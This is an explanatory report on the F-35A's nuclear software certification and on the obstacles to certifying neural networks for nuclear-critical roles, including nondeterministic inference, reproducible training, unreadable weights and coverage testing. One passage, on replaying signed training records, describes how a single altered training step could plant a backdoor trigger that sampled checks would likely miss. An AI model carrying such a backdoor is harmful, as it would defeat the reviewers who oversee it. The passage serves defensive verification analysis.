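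- They tested the software in the company's laboratory, where its engineers configured and operated the equipment.

The reviewers wrote that they had "continually strived for independence" but sometimes had to rely on Lockheed Martin. Program office officials told the Inspector General that the Air Force had no F-35A test laboratory, equipment or software of its own because the contractor owned them.

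This reliance could weaken a review in several ways. If the developer decides which source code is relevant, the reviewers may never see a hidden function elsewhere that affects the nuclear software. Engineers who run the reviewers' tests can also learn what the reviewers are looking for, although the rules require reviewers to keep their methods from the developer. And a fault in the laboratory's equipment could mislead both teams.

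The program office and the Safety Center agreed on how to proceed in December 2021. The Center accepted the review on 20 July 2022 and certified the aircraft's nuclear safety design. The published evaluation does not describe what the reviewers or the contractor had to change.

The Inspector General examined the certification of the F-35A, F-15E, and B-2 and concluded that all three aircraft had met the requirements and that the F-35A's reviewers had remained independent. The office interviewed the reviewers and program office officials, compared the review's findings with other safety reports, and confirmed that the reviewers had signed a statement of independence. It did not assess the technical accuracy of the certification.

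Colonel Andrew Lazar, the Safety Center's chief of weapons safety, objected to the draft in March 2024. He agreed that the aircraft had eventually been certified under the proper rules, but said that the reviewers had not stayed independent and that the review had not followed the F-35A's Certification Requirements Plan. He asked the Inspector General to state that the review had initially failed to comply and that the Safety Center had intervened to correct this.

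The Inspector General's office kept its conclusion. It replied that the Center had not documented a breach of the Air Force's instructions and that the Certification Requirements Plan was not a regulation. It also said the details of the software review were outside the scope of its evaluation.

Neither office disputes that the reviewers used Lockheed Martin's laboratory and staff, so the two seem to disagree mostly about what independence requires. The Air Force's rules required technical, managerial and financial independence but did not define these terms. The finding of compliance is less reassuring as a result, because it is hard to show that reviewers met an undefined requirement. But the Safety Center had the authority to reject the review and was clearly willing to challenge it, so its eventual acceptance is somewhat reassuring.

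The Inspector General made four recommendations for the Air Force's software manual. It should explain:

- how to select the reviewers
- what the three kinds of independence mean, and how to achieve and document them
- how reviewers may use the contractor's laboratory, equipment and software when the government has none
- how to record and coordinate changes to the software during a review, and what the reviewers' responsibilities are

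The Inspector General analysed the March 2020 manual because the F-35A's reviewers had worked under it. The August 2022 version allows reviewers and developers to share a laboratory if safeguards are in place, but still does not specify whether the developer's engineers may operate the equipment for the reviewers. The Air Force accepted all four recommendations and planned to publish a revised manual in April 2025, but it did not meet that date.

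### New versions arrived during certification

Lockheed Martin was developing other software versions while officials argued about one. *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal year 2025 by the Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E), gives dates for the main versions. The table lists these dates alongside the steps in nuclear certification.

| Date | Nuclear certification | General software releases |
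|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | 30R07 first flies |
| June 2021 | Reviewers complete their report on 30P06.041 | |
| September 2021 | Last B61-12 test drops | 30R06 enters service |
| October 2021 | Safety Center alleges a loss of independence | |
| December 2021 | Program office and Safety Center agree on a way forward | 30R08 first flies |
| May 2022 | | 30R07 enters service |
| July 2022 | Safety Center accepts the review | |
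| September 2022 | Design certification | |
| October 2023 | Operational certification | 30R08 still in testing |

Judging by its number, 30P06.041 was probably a build of 30R06. If so, its successor was flying before the reviewers finished, and entered service two months before the Safety Center accepted their work. Operational certification came nearly 28 months after the reviewers' report. The dispute accounts for about nine of those months, and the operating units also had to train and pass inspections, so the review was not the only cause of the delay.

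It is unclear whether nuclear-certified F-35As keep a separate software version. The "-US" suffix in the reviewed software's full name, 30P06.041-US, could indicate a special build, but it may mean something else. Heflin's Air Force article *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone* stated that only units with a nuclear mission would receive the hardware and staff needed for nuclear-capable aircraft. But an Air Force spokesperson later told Breaking Defense that the service expected all its F-35As to have a nuclear-certified configuration eventually.

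The Air Force appears to intend to maintain the F-35A's nuclear certification. HigherGov's *F-35 Squadrons*, a summary of the fiscal year 2026 budget request, describes a project to maintain the aircraft's nuclear capability through later upgrades. The project includes software regression testing, tests of the system that monitors and controls the weapon, and updates to nuclear safety documents.

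### What happened to the frequent releases

Block 4 is the F-35's main upgrade programme and adds weapons, sensors and electronic warfare capabilities. Its delivery plan, Continuous Capability Development and Delivery, was meant to improve the aircraft in small steps. The B61-12 was the first weapon to complete integration during this modernization phase, but an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that an F-35A does not need the other Block 4 upgrades to use it.

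The planned release dates for versions 30R06, 30R07 and 30R08 were 10 to 13 months apart. DOT&E found that the developers had expected to need four builds of 30R06 and three each of 30R07 and 30R08, but needed seven, eight and at least thirteen, respectively. At the end of September 2025, 30R08 was 30 months late and had not yet entered general service.

These delays have probably made nuclear certification easier to keep current. A certification that takes more than two years will fall behind yearly releases, but no new version for the older F-35 computers entered service in the 40 months after May 2022. DOT&E attributed the problems with 30R08 to unstable software, missing capabilities and newly discovered faults, and did not mention nuclear certification.

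During fiscal year 2025, operational testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, including six in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The reports show that an update can pass a developer's tests and still break something that used to work, but they covered general combat software and are not evidence that an update disturbed a nuclear function.

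Testers also found that pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance system does not record these restarts automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them. The Department of the Air Force's software manual requires developers to set a maximum acceptable rate for recoverable faults that could affect Critical Signals. If any nuclear functions depend on the mission systems, the missing records would make it harder to tell how often a restart could affect those signals.

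### New computers and the position in 2026

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) replaces the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays, and introduces commercial operating systems, according to HigherGov's *F-35 C2D2*. DOT&E describes TR-3 as a "rehost" of the capabilities on the older TR-2 computers. Moving nuclear critical software to a new processor calls for another NSCCA, so a nuclear-capable TR-3 aircraft would need one if any of that software runs on the computers being replaced.

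TR-3 had so many problems that the military put new aircraft into storage. The program office and Lockheed Martin then created a reduced version of the software by disabling some combat functions that already worked on TR-2, and the services agreed to accept aircraft with it. Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 TR-3 aircraft by the end of September 2025, but according to DOT&E, none of those delivered to the US services was capable of combat.

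Accepting an unfinished aircraft in this way can make sense for training. Nuclear certification is less flexible, because the Safety Center may reject partial releases. A partial release could still qualify, but only if the missing functions did not affect nuclear safety and the rest met every applicable requirement.

The original 2018 plan called for 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026. The current plan includes fewer and aims to finish in 2031, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*. In fiscal year 2025, F-35s could perform all their assigned missions only 25% of the time, down from 38% in 2021. Air Force officials attributed the low rate partly to delayed software for new aircraft, along with corrosion and a lack of spare parts, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*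 (2026).

### How the Air Force limits continuous delivery

Continuous delivery means releasing software in small, frequent updates that pass through automated tests. An attachment that the Department of the Air Force added to its manual in 2022 prohibits this method for nuclear critical software and for any other software that requires an NSCCA or NSATE. Developers can still work in short cycles and deliver unfinished versions to one another, but they cannot send each new version straight to operational units.

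The manual's main objection to continuous delivery is that it requires only the developer's tests and any further checks the program office orders. Nuclear critical software also needs independent reviewers. The manual notes that civil aviation authorities and the US regulator of nuclear power plants also require independent verification.

The manual treats nuclear critical software as a whole because two components that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, for example if both use the same area of memory. Certifying only the component that changed would therefore not solve the problem.

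Other software on the same aircraft may use continuous delivery if the program office isolates it from the nuclear critical software. The design needs several protections:

- **Partitioning:** the two kinds of software share no memory.
- **No input:** the nuclear critical software accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- **One-way status reports:** the nuclear critical software can send out information, such as the weapon's status, over a physical link that carries data only in that direction.
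- **Encryption:** if Critical Signals pass through outside software, that software must be unable to decrypt them.

The nuclear critical software must send its status reports automatically rather than on request, because a request is an input and a badly formed one could exploit a fault in the program that reads it. Under the manual, a shared data bus does not count as one-way if a controller decides which device may transmit, because a change to one device could then alter how the whole connection behaves.

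Encryption does not stop outside software from losing a message, so a frequently updated program should not be the only route for a Safing Command.

Independent reviewers check the design, the release process and the regression tests before continuous delivery begins. If they and the Safety Center approve, the program office can release updates to the isolated software without a new certification each time. Automated regression tests must run on every release. The manual tells program offices to add resources rather than cut tests to meet a deadline. For example, if the full set takes 30 hours on one test rig, ten rigs could finish it in about three hours.

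The tests concentrate on connections and shared hardware, such as network controllers. For example, a routine map update of 5 megabytes would take 0.4 seconds to pass through a controller that handles 100 megabits per second. If a Safing Command had to wait for that transfer to finish, the command would miss the 200-millisecond limit in the earlier prearm example, even though the map software could not read or change it. A test that fills the controller with traffic could reveal this delay.

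The Safety Center can still order a new NSCCA or NSATE of unchanged nuclear critical software if enough changes accumulate around it. Each update might pass its own tests, but many updates together might create conditions that the original reviewers never considered.

### A monthly model update outside the partition

Suppose a bomber has a neural network that identifies enemy radars from their signals and marks them on a cockpit map. Engineers retrain it every month on new recordings. The network runs on its own processor and cannot send data to the computer that controls the nuclear weapons.

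The first version goes through the certification process so that independent reviewers can examine this separation. Each month after that, the engineers freeze the new weights and measure how accurately the network identifies radars. The release system then runs the regression tests. It tries to send data the wrong way across the one-way link, overloads any shared network hardware, and checks that Safing Commands still arrive on time. It also confirms that the nuclear critical software still matches the certified copy.

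If every test passes, the update can go to the aircraft without another nuclear certification, even if retraining changed every weight in the network. The reviewers rely on the barrier around the network rather than on a prediction of what the network will do. A badly trained network could still fail to recognize a radar and endanger the crew, but it could not send a release signal.

The barrier would offer less protection if the same map displayed the weapon's status. The weapon computer might correctly report that the weapon was prearmed, but a faulty update could make the map show it as safe. The crew might then fail to withdraw consent. The designers could avoid this by keeping the crew's main weapon display on the nuclear critical side.

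### The same update inside the partition

Now suppose the network estimates a missile's position for navigation validation, as in the earlier example, and engineers want to update it monthly because terrain and radar conditions change. The network would most likely need an NSCCA, so they could not use continuous delivery.

Each new version would need its own certification. If a review took six months, one team working on one version at a time could certify two versions a year, and ten of the twelve monthly updates would never enter service. Certifying all twelve would require running six reviews at once, and each version would still be at least six months old when crews received it. If the only suitable laboratory belonged to the contractor, as with the F-35A, the reviewers would also have to compete with the developer for time there.

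The Air Force's rules for continuous delivery do not let nuclear critical software process any input from the frequently updated side. Even a network that could only veto a release would break this rule. The rule also excludes moving the network outside the partition and having a small certified program check its estimates. Such a check could miss a gradual error. For example, a program that rejected any sudden jump of more than a kilometre would still accept an error that grew by 10 metres per second and reached 6 kilometres after ten minutes. Because the rule excludes all such input, certifiers do not have to judge whether a particular check is good enough.

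The rule is strict and could prevent some useful safety features. For example, a frequently updated network might be good at detecting that a missile was off course. The program office could request a deviation, but it would then need to show that the network's mistakes could not cause harm. Certifying a new version once a year would probably be easier, though the network would be somewhat out of date.

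A crew member could also enter a network's recommendation by hand on the other side of the partition, but would have the same difficulty checking it as with the planning tools discussed earlier.

### Weapon systems still in development

The Department of the Air Force makes program offices responsible for designing weapon systems so that the components that affect Critical Signals need as few updates as possible. This is easier in a new weapon system, where nuclear and ordinary functions can be separated before the software is written, than in an existing aircraft, where they may already share computers.

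The same rules apply to the B-21 bomber, which the F-35 Joint Program Office listed in 2021 as a future carrier of the B61-12, and to Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile. The F-35A case suggests what their program offices should arrange early, although it does not show how either program will divide its software. The offices could write access to source code into the development contract and pay for a test laboratory that the government controls. Reviewers of new software may ask to see the programs connected to it if they suspect a safety problem, but this right is of little use if the contractor can refuse.

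Older aircraft are harder to change. The F-16, which the program office also listed as a B61-12 carrier, has had a nuclear role for decades. If nuclear-certified software cannot feasibly meet current development standards, the manual lets developers modify it under the standard they originally used to write it. This avoids an expensive rewrite but can preserve a design that was never meant for frequent updates.

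## Deterministic execution and reproducible builds

Regression tests protect an aircraft only if its software behaves in flight as it did on the test rig. The Air Force's rules therefore cover how a program runs and how its developers build it, as well as what it does. It helps to separate three properties:

- **Deterministic execution:** the same program, given the same input in the same state, produces the same output on every run.
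- **Reproducible build:** anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same executable, bit for bit.
- **Predictable behaviour:** someone who has studied the program can tell what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

SHA-256, a function that computes a file's fingerprint, is deterministic, and developers can build it reproducibly from short, public source code. Yet nobody can predict a new file's fingerprint without running the function. A neural network can be unpredictable in the same way, even if repeated runs on the same input give identical results.

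### What the manual requires

The Department of the Air Force requires coding standards that "mandate deterministic and maintainable execution". Its software manual adds more specific rules on memory, compilation and hardware.

| Rule | Software it covers | What it would mean for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards must mandate deterministic execution | All software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE | No random choice among possible answers |
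| No memory allocation after start-up | All software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE | The program reserves space in advance for its largest input and all intermediate results |
| No just-in-time compilation, and the same memory map on every run | Application software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE | The developer compiles every routine before delivery |
| No general-purpose computers | Components that affect Critical Signals | No ordinary servers or workstations |
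| Nothing that makes the order of execution vary, such as random algorithms or assigning processor cores during operation | Only software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands | A fixed schedule for every calculation |

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into processor instructions while the program runs. Those instructions can differ between runs, so they may not match the ones the reviewers examined. A memory map sets where the program and its data sit in memory.

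Software for neural networks often breaks the compilation rule, because it tunes itself to the machine. An autotuner tries several versions of a routine on the local processor and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most large networks. The search chose the same version on all three types for only three of nine typical calculations. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because small timing differences decided between versions that were almost equally fast.

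The manual bars general-purpose computers from any component that affects Critical Signals because their operating systems generally cannot guarantee that a task will finish by a strict deadline. This rule would exclude the servers that run large language models. The manual allows general-purpose computers for limited uses such as test equipment, so the imagined maintenance network could run on an ordinary workstation, but the navigation network would need a dedicated processor.

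The ban on varying execution is the strictest rule but covers the least software. It belongs to a group of rules meant to stop programs from locking up and delaying a Safing Command. This concern with timing fits a neural network less well, because a network can answer on time and still give different answers to the same input. If such a network helped to initiate a Critical Signal, only the more general rules would restrict it, and the manual leaves much of their detail to the developer's coding standards.

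### From a rounding error to a different answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The program often picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Engineers can remove this randomness by having the program always pick the highest-scoring token, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers.

The common 32-bit number format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above that. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

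- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no 16,777,217 and each addition rounds back down.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

Many networks use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. There the same thing happens at 256.

Each output of a layer is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A GPU splits the sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines them. The split depends on the kernel (the routine that performs the calculation) and the type of processor. It can also depend on the batch, the group of inputs that the processor handles together. A busy server batches each user's request with whatever else has arrived. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that a different batch size can change how a kernel splits its sums, and therefore how the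 results are rounded.

Most of these differences have no visible effect, because one token is clearly more probable than the rest. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore chose different tokens, and the answers diverged further because each chosen token became part of the input for the next.

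A network that only answers yes or no has the same weakness when its score is close to the threshold.

### How often outputs change

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a language model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 of the runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

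Both answers are true, but the test shows how a reviewer could miss a rare output. At the same rate of variation, a reviewer who repeated the prompt 50 times would have a 67% chance of missing the rarer wording.

The same researchers found that the main cause of the varying results was the changing batch size, which rises and falls with the server's other traffic. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's thousands of arithmetic units, which can finish in an unpredictable order. But when the researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, they got identical bits each time.

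Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran several models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both figures fell to zero on that set, although small differences remained on others.

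Cooper and colleagues compared three models on three GPU types. The models produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the problem set. The 32-bit method that Yuan's team had developed reduced that share to 0.51% or less.

They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt included the current date, and when a comparison ran over two calendar days, the results differed on up to 38% of problems. The software was behaving correctly, because the date was an input. Reviewers who left the date out of the certified configuration could waste much time looking for a hardware fault.

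More precision makes changed tokens rarer but does not rule them out. Cooper's team found that the gap in score between the two leading tokens was below 0.1 for about 1% of tokens and below 0.001 for about 1 in 10,000. A gap of 0.1 makes the leading token about 11% more probable than its rival. Ten times more precision therefore makes changed tokens roughly ten times rarer. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it does not meet a requirement that something must never happen.

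### Remedies and their costs

A batch-invariant kernel splits its sums in the same way at every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, about 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

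The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper's proposed system generates text quickly, checks it against a slower deterministic run and discards any tokens that do not match. *CoRun* (2026) uses a simpler method that keeps most of the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same shape. This avoids most batch-invariant kernels, which slowed matrix multiplication 36-fold in the worst case.

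These modes do not always give identical results. *Vosti* (2026) tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, and the deterministic mode of SGLang while varying the batch size, the way the server divided long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Both modes produced mismatched scores. *Vosti* then presents its own system and uses an automated solver to prove that selected kernels always give identical bits.

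Getting the same result from different processors requires control over every rounding step. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the network's largest calculations and avoided the GPU circuits whose rounding differs between generations. The outputs of those calculations then matched bit for bit on all three GPU types. Across the 12 combinations of model and problem set, a single token still changed, which the researchers traced to a routine they had not fixed.

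Much of this overhead comes from serving many users at once. A weapon computer could process one input at a time, with one compiled program on one type of processor, which would remove the differences in batch, kernel and hardware. The reviewers' test equipment might be the harder problem, because an emulation would have to round exactly as the real hardware does to count as equivalent. Cooper's team describes a project called Hawkeye that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors but runs about ten times slower.

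The simplest remedy is single-threaded execution, in which one processor core adds the numbers in the same order every time. A network with a million weights needs roughly a million multiplications per input, so a core that performs a billion per second would take about a millisecond. A language model with 70 billion weights would take about 70 seconds per token, or nearly two hours for a 100-token answer. The method would suit a small network that classifies radar signals but is too slow for a large language model.

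Integer arithmetic avoids the problem in another way, because adding whole numbers requires no rounding. If the weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, no product exceeds 16,384 in magnitude. A 32-bit total can hold more than 130,000 such products without overflowing, which is enough for most layers. But converting a network to integers changes it, and some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, usually still need fractions.

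Designers could also prevent rounding differences from reversing a result near the pass threshold. Suppose the maintenance network passes a component when its score is above zero. The program could instead return "test again" for any score between −0.001 and 0.001. A rounding difference smaller than 0.001 could then change "pass" to "test again", but never to "fail". Engineers would have to prove an upper limit on the rounding difference, because measurements of typical differences do not establish one.

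Bit-exact inference is thus an engineering problem with known solutions. For a small network on dedicated hardware, they may cost very little.

### Retraining as a rebuild

Reviewers can rebuild a neural network's inference program like any other software, but they would have to retrain the network on the same data and get exactly the same numbers to rebuild the weights.

Training has more sources of variation than inference. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and large runs combine sums from many GPUs. Fixing the random number generator's starting value, or seed, does not guarantee identical results, because different processors can produce different random numbers from the same seed. A tiny difference in one step also carries over into every later step.

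Researchers have largely solved reproducible training for small networks. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports training small networks on medical images twice each, on the same hardware, and getting identical fingerprints for the weights. In one network, rewriting the operation that caused variation added about 1% to the training time. The general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, adds 20% to 30%.

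Reproducing results on one machine may not be enough for nuclear certification, because independent reviewers assemble their own tools and might use different processors. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that people could check it on other hardware. They fixed the order of every sum and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. Some processors treated extremely small numbers differently, so the team made all of them follow the least capable type.

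The run used 48 GPUs for about 28 days and took 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, such as a computer with a consumer graphics card, and compare the result with a published fingerprint. Ordinary training software ran the same model 5.2 to 6.8 times faster. Partly because their software was slower, the team used a tenth as much training text as a similar open model had, and their model scored lower on most tests.

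*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation, for networks that calculate with 4-bit numbers. The software expresses the terms of a sum as whole-number multiples of a common unit and estimates their total, ignoring minus signs. If this total is certain to stay below 2²⁴, the 24-digit limit from the earlier example, no partial sum needs rounding and every order of addition gives the same answer. If the software cannot confirm this for a sum, it recomputes that sum exactly.

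With this method, 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors. Across several models, the method increased the time per step by 12% to 61% for larger inputs. But 200 steps is a very short run, and training Donaghy's smaller model took about 400 times as many.

The scale researchers have reached is probably enough for the networks most likely to sit near a Critical Signal. A radar classifier with a million weights might take hours to train, and reviewers could train it again. A large commercial language model is much harder to reproduce, and its developer would have to use reproducible methods from the start because nobody can add them to a finished run.

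### Could a signed record replace retraining?

If full retraining costs too much, the developer could instead supply a digitally signed training record that lists fingerprints of the data, the code and the weights at each step. The signature would show who made the record and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the record was true.

The Air Force does not accept a comparable promise for ordinary software, since it expects reviewers to rebuild even a signed executable. A record that reviewers could not check would give them less evidence about the weights than they normally have about a compiled program.

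A record is much more useful if reviewers can replay it. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, each step starts from a known state and should end with a known fingerprint. Replaying the whole run on one GPU of the kind they used would take about 3.7 years, but the team saved the model every 100 steps, so reviewers could split the run into about 810 segments and check them on many machines at once.

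Checking only a sample would be risky. If a saboteur altered one of the 80,957 steps, reviewers who replayed 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2% chance of replaying it. One altered step might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Donaghy's team notes that a few examples can do this.

A signed record could therefore substitute for retraining only if the reviewers replayed all of it, which means doing the same calculations in smaller pieces. Because the manual only recommends the bit-for-bit comparison, the Safety Center might be able to accept less. Even a complete replay would show only that the weights came from the declared data and code. Looking at each of the 332 million documents in Donaghy's data set for one second would take a person more than ten years.

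### Repeatable but not predictable

If engineers achieved all of this for the missile's navigation network, every run on the same input would give identical output, and reviewers would have retrained the network to identical weights. One test would then establish what the network does with a given input, and investigators could replay any failure exactly. Both are valuable, and neither is possible when the network varies from run to run.

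But the test would cover only that input. Even a 16-by-16 grid of 8-bit radar values has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test.

Sensor noise further limits the value of exact arithmetic. The smallest change in an 8-bit reading is about 0.4% of its full range, whereas one rounding in 32-bit arithmetic normally changes a number by at most 0.000006%. Two flights over the same hill would give the network slightly different readings, so the exact input from a test might never occur again. Reviewers could see which changes in a reading would matter in the earlier altitude check, but exact arithmetic does not let them see this in a trained network.

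Reviewers might reasonably prefer a network whose output varies in the last digit but provably stays within safe limits to a bit-exact network whose output limits are unknown. However, the bit-exact network would better fit the manual's wording on determinism.

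## Readable source code and unreadable weights

Even if a network gives identical results on every run, reviewers need to know what it will do with untested inputs. With ordinary software, they can often work this out from the source code. The Department of the Air Force tells reviewers to evaluate software at the source code level, and expects all source code, including code generated by a tool, to be understandable and easy to audit.

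Generated code can meet this standard because the tool starts from a design that people wrote. Suppose an engineer draws a diagram with a box labelled "block release below 300 feet", and a tool turns the diagram into C. The C code will contain a comparison with 300, which a reviewer can match to the box. The software manual generally applies to products of "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". Training does not fit this description well, because training examples show which answers the engineers want but do not state a rule that a tool could translate.

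The manual also requires application software to be written in Ada, C or C++. Engineers usually train networks in Python, so they would have to convert the finished network. A converter could put the weights in a table and write a short loop that multiplies and adds, or it could write out every multiplication. A million weights would then give about a million lines like "h17 = h17 + 0.0313 * x4". A reviewer could follow any of these lines without learning how the network recognizes an aircraft.

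### Rules that depend on reading the code

Developers must trace nuclear safety requirements through the specifications, design, code and tests, down to the smallest software unit, typically a single function. Suppose navigation software must report a position as uncertain when its inertial system and radar disagree by more than 500 metres. In an ordinary program, one function might make this comparison, and a reviewer could check it in a few minutes.

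For a neural network, the engineers would add training examples in which the two sources disagree, then test the network on examples they had kept out of training. They could trace the requirement to those examples and tests, but not to particular weights. The network might also learn a different rule that fits the same examples. If all the examples of disagreement came from flights over mountains, it might report uncertainty only over mountains.

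Tracing a neural network's weights back to requirements is harder still. Reviewers of ordinary code can notice a function that serves no requirement and ask why it is there. But almost any weight in a network may affect how well it meets every requirement, so an unwanted function may not stand out.

Civil aviation has the same difficulty. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) is the report of an aerospace research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It explains that existing safety processes require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the design, such as source code. Learned functions lack such a specification, which is partly why the report calls for new approaches to machine learning.

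The manual also requires the lowest-level components that start or pass on a Critical Signal to have no other purpose. A system that uses a network could still comply if a short, ordinary routine sent the signal and the network supplied only one of the conditions for sending it. The routine would be easy to review, but the decision would still depend partly on the network.

The individual parts of a network often have several purposes. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer calculates, together with the weights that produce and use it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model with 8 billion weights. It helps the model produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

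Unused code is prohibited too, and developers must remove obsolete code that they cannot test. The closest equivalent in a network might be a neuron that stays at zero throughout a million tests. Engineers could delete it, but it might respond to a rare and dangerous condition.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe one obstacle to reading a neural network like a computer program. Two parts of a network can have a strong connection even if they are never active together on realistic inputs. The team had earlier found many connections in one of Anthropic's commercial models that went unused across millions of tokens. A reviewer who saw only the weights could mistake such a connection for a working part of the network.

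It is also hard to confirm that an unwanted function has been removed. "Unlearning" methods retrain a language model to forget a subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

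### Full statement coverage from a few inputs

The manual's preferred evidence that a program has no unused code is statement coverage, the share of its statements that run at least once during testing. The Department of the Air Force calls this method conclusive on that point but does not treat full coverage as proof that the program is correct.

Full coverage takes some effort in ordinary software. The statements that handle a failed sensor run only when testers simulate a failure, and those that cancel consent run only when testers withdraw it. Each branch they reach handles a case that a programmer considered.

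A simple network's inference program repeats the same arithmetic for every layer, and its main branch is the step that replaces negative values with zero. One input will often run every statement, because at least one value in some layer is likely to be negative. Testers could reach 100% coverage with one or two radar images and still know almost nothing about how the network classifies other images. Writing each of the million multiplications as a separate statement would not help, since every input runs all of them.

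Each combination of zero and non-zero neurons in a network is roughly equivalent to a path through an ordinary program, because the output follows one fixed formula within that combination. A network with 1,000 neurons that can each be zero or non-zero has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Many can never occur, but testers could still try only a tiny fraction of the rest.

Very small control networks are an exception. If a network takes four 8-bit readings and keeps no memory of earlier ones, it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A machine that ran a million tests per second could try them all in 72 minutes, and the reviewers would not need to understand the weights. With six readings, the same machine would need about nine years. A language model that reads thousands of words has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

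### Neuron coverage

Since statement coverage is easy to achieve, researchers have proposed measuring coverage inside the network. In 2017, Pei and colleagues at Columbia and Lehigh universities introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Their tool, DeepXplore, searched for inputs that activated more neurons and also made several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including dangerous steering decisions by driving networks. But the disagreements also pointed to errors, so the number found does not show how much neuron coverage contributed.

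A network can pass tests with full neuron coverage and still be unsafe. Suppose a network takes two readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 20. One neuron calculates max(0, *a* − *b*), another calculates max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is their sum, which must never exceed 10. Together, the test inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) activate both neurons, and each gives an output of 2, so both tests pass with 100% neuron coverage. But the input (12, 1) gives 11, which is above the limit.

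In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing methods for finding a network's errors to increase neuron coverage as well. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, test inputs that were less natural, and a set of tests that favoured some of the network's possible answers over others. This is fairly strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. A low figure might still indicate that the test inputs are too similar, but a high one would not justify certification.

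Coverage is even harder to interpret for large language models. Their neurons often use smooth functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold the testers choose.

### What a million successful tests would show

Testers could instead treat the network as a closed box and estimate how often it fails. If each independent test has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to *e*^(−*np*). The 95% upper bound, given earlier as about 3/*n*, is the value of *p* that would give a perfect record only 5% of the time:

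*e*^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A million successful tests would therefore support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about three in a million. To claim a rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A small network that takes a millisecond per input could finish them in 50 minutes. A language model that takes five seconds per answer would need about 174 days on one machine, and someone would have to judge whether each of the 3 million answers was acceptable.

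If one test failed, the testers would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim. Retraining the network to correct that failure would produce a new network, so the testers would have to restart the count.

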